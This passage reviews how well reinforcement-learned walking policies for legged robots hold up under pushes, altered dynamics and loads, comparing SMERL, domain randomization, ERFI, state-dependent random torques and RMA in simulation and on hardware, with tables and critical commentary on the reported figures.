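| Force | Best policy without force | Best policy for this force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −72 |
| 100 | −84 | −84 |
| 300 | −424 | −223 |
| 500 | −670 | −284 |
| 700 | −914 | −770 |
| 900 | −1,283 | −1,238 |

The policy with the best nominal return was also best at a force of 100, but not at 300 or above. At 900, all five policies did badly, with little difference between them.

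Trying five policies in turn is reasonable for a lasting fault if the robot can survive the trials, but it is less useful for a single unexpected push. The test pushes always came at the same time in the episode, so a policy that survived its trial was likely to survive again.

The theory behind SMERL also covers fewer kinds of changes than the experiments do. It assumes that the best policy for the changed environment would produce exactly the same movements in the original one. This can be true when the change is an obstacle the robot can avoid, but a heavier torso alters almost any movement.

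### Random torques in place of random parameters

Domain randomization can vary only the properties that a simulator lets its users change. Cha and colleagues tried to remove this limit on TOCABI. They began with the observation that changing a parameter has the same effect as adding a torque at the joints. For a joint whose inertia is higher than normal by $\tilde M$,

$$(\bar M + \tilde M)\,\ddot q = \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \bar M\,\ddot q = \tau - \tilde M\,\ddot q$$

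The heavier joint on the left moves like a normal joint with an extra torque of $-\tilde M \ddot q$. Varying the inertia is therefore equivalent to training with random torques of this one form. A spring in the joint adds a torque that depends on the joint's angle, and no choice of mass, friction or damping can reproduce that torque.

Their method generates the extra torque with a small neural network that receives the robot's state. The program draws new random weights for this network in every episode and never trains them, so each episode has its own arbitrary but consistent physics. The torque can reach 50 N·m at each joint, and a similar force on the body can reach 80 N. Half of the simulated robots train without the extra torque and force, so that the policy also learns a normal gait.

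Cha and colleagues compared the method with domain randomization and with ERFI, an earlier method that adds random forces. All three trained with delays of up to 10 milliseconds, but only domain randomization varied masses and ground friction. The researchers then commanded a forward speed of 0.8 m/s and measured the average speed over three training runs:

| Test | Domain randomization | ERFI | State-dependent torques |
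|---|---|---|---|
| Normal joints | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Highest joint damping and friction | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Springs in the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Soft, rough ground and altered feet | All three fell | 0.31 m/s, two of three fell | 0.47 m/s, none fell |

The new method had the highest speed in every test, but it lost more than half its speed with springs and over 40% on soft ground. The springs had a stiffness of 250 N·m per radian, so a joint had to move only 0.2 radians (11 degrees) for the spring's torque to reach the 50 N·m limit from training.

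The figures for domain randomization may understate its performance. In a separate test at the same commanded speed, the study reports that domain randomization had a root-mean-square speed error of 0.20 m/s. An average speed of 0.42 m/s would imply an error of at least 0.38 m/s, so the two results cannot describe the same performance.

In the next test, domain randomization beat ERFI. Cha and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated robots at 0.4 m/s, first within the ranges used for domain randomization and then with ranges about 10% wider:

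| Method | Original ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| ERFI | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| State-dependent torques | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The researchers suggest that ERFI's performance suffered because its random forces were present in training but absent from the test. That can't be the whole explanation, since the new method's training also included extra torques that were absent from the test. A simpler possibility is that the domain randomization controller was trained with the variations in mass and friction used in this test and the ERFI controller was not. The new method's controller wasn't trained with them either, which makes its result more impressive.

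On the real TOCABI, all three methods followed commands about equally well on a laboratory floor. The team then fitted the robot with different feet and extra batteries and had it walk on a soft gym mat. All three randomized policies fell, ERFI had mixed results, and all three policies trained with state-dependent torques succeeded. If two methods were equally good, three successes to none in the expected direction would occur by chance about once in 20 attempts. The hardware result is therefore encouraging but not conclusive, and it agrees with the simulations.

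### How far the gains extend beyond training

Domain randomization keeps much of its benefit just outside the training range, but the tests there are often mild. In Cha and colleagues' wider test, masses varied from 0.56 to 1.44 times normal instead of 0.6 to 1.4. If each mass was drawn uniformly, about 91% of its values were still inside the old range. The fall in success from 94.1% to 89.5% therefore doesn't show that the policy would lose only a few points under a large change. The paper also gives two different friction ranges for this test, so it is unclear how slippery the floors were.

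Changes much larger than those in training can remove nearly all the benefit, though this depends on the robot and the training method. Dai and colleagues' two-legged robot almost always fell under a 15 kg load, five times the maximum in their narrow training range. The RMA policy did better on a real four-legged Unitree A1. It had trained with up to 6 kg but carried up to 12 kg, the robot's own weight, with a high success rate over five trials. Without the network that estimated the conditions, the robot mostly stayed upright with more than 8 kg but did not move forward.

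Widening the range and adding memory helped Dai and colleagues' robot too, but less evenly. These results from their simulated tests cover three training runs per method:

| Method | Success, 15 kg load | Success, friction 0.25 | Motor power, load / low friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 3% | 54% | 394 / 207 W |
| Wide range with RMA | 70% | 95% | 134 / 64 W |
| Parameters fitted to target data | 96% | 0% | 118 / 454 W |
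| Learned model fitted to target data | 97% | 99% | 88 / 55 W |

With the load, RMA's success rate had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between runs. RMA also used about 50% more power than the best method, which fits the idea that wide ranges leave even an adaptive policy somewhat cautious.

The two methods at the bottom used about 30 minutes of data from the test condition, then trained further before the final evaluation, an advantage that a stress test normally excludes. Their scores measure how well a developer can repair a policy for a known problem, not how well a frozen policy handles an unexpected one.

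The last method used the data to correct a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. The policy then trained inside this model in stretches of 100 steps (2 seconds). When Dai and colleagues lengthened the stretches to 1,000 steps, success on the slippery floor dropped from 93.6% to 12.6% in a separate simulated test, as prediction errors accumulated. Using data from only one policy was also risky. In one case, the resulting model predicted steady walking under a policy that made the robot collapse immediately in the physics simulator.

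On the real robot, the repaired policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oiled surface, where the original policy had failed every time. With only five trials, the true success rate with the load could be as low as 34% at 95% confidence. Collecting the data may also be hard on the robot, since it has to walk for half an hour in conditions where its original policy falls.
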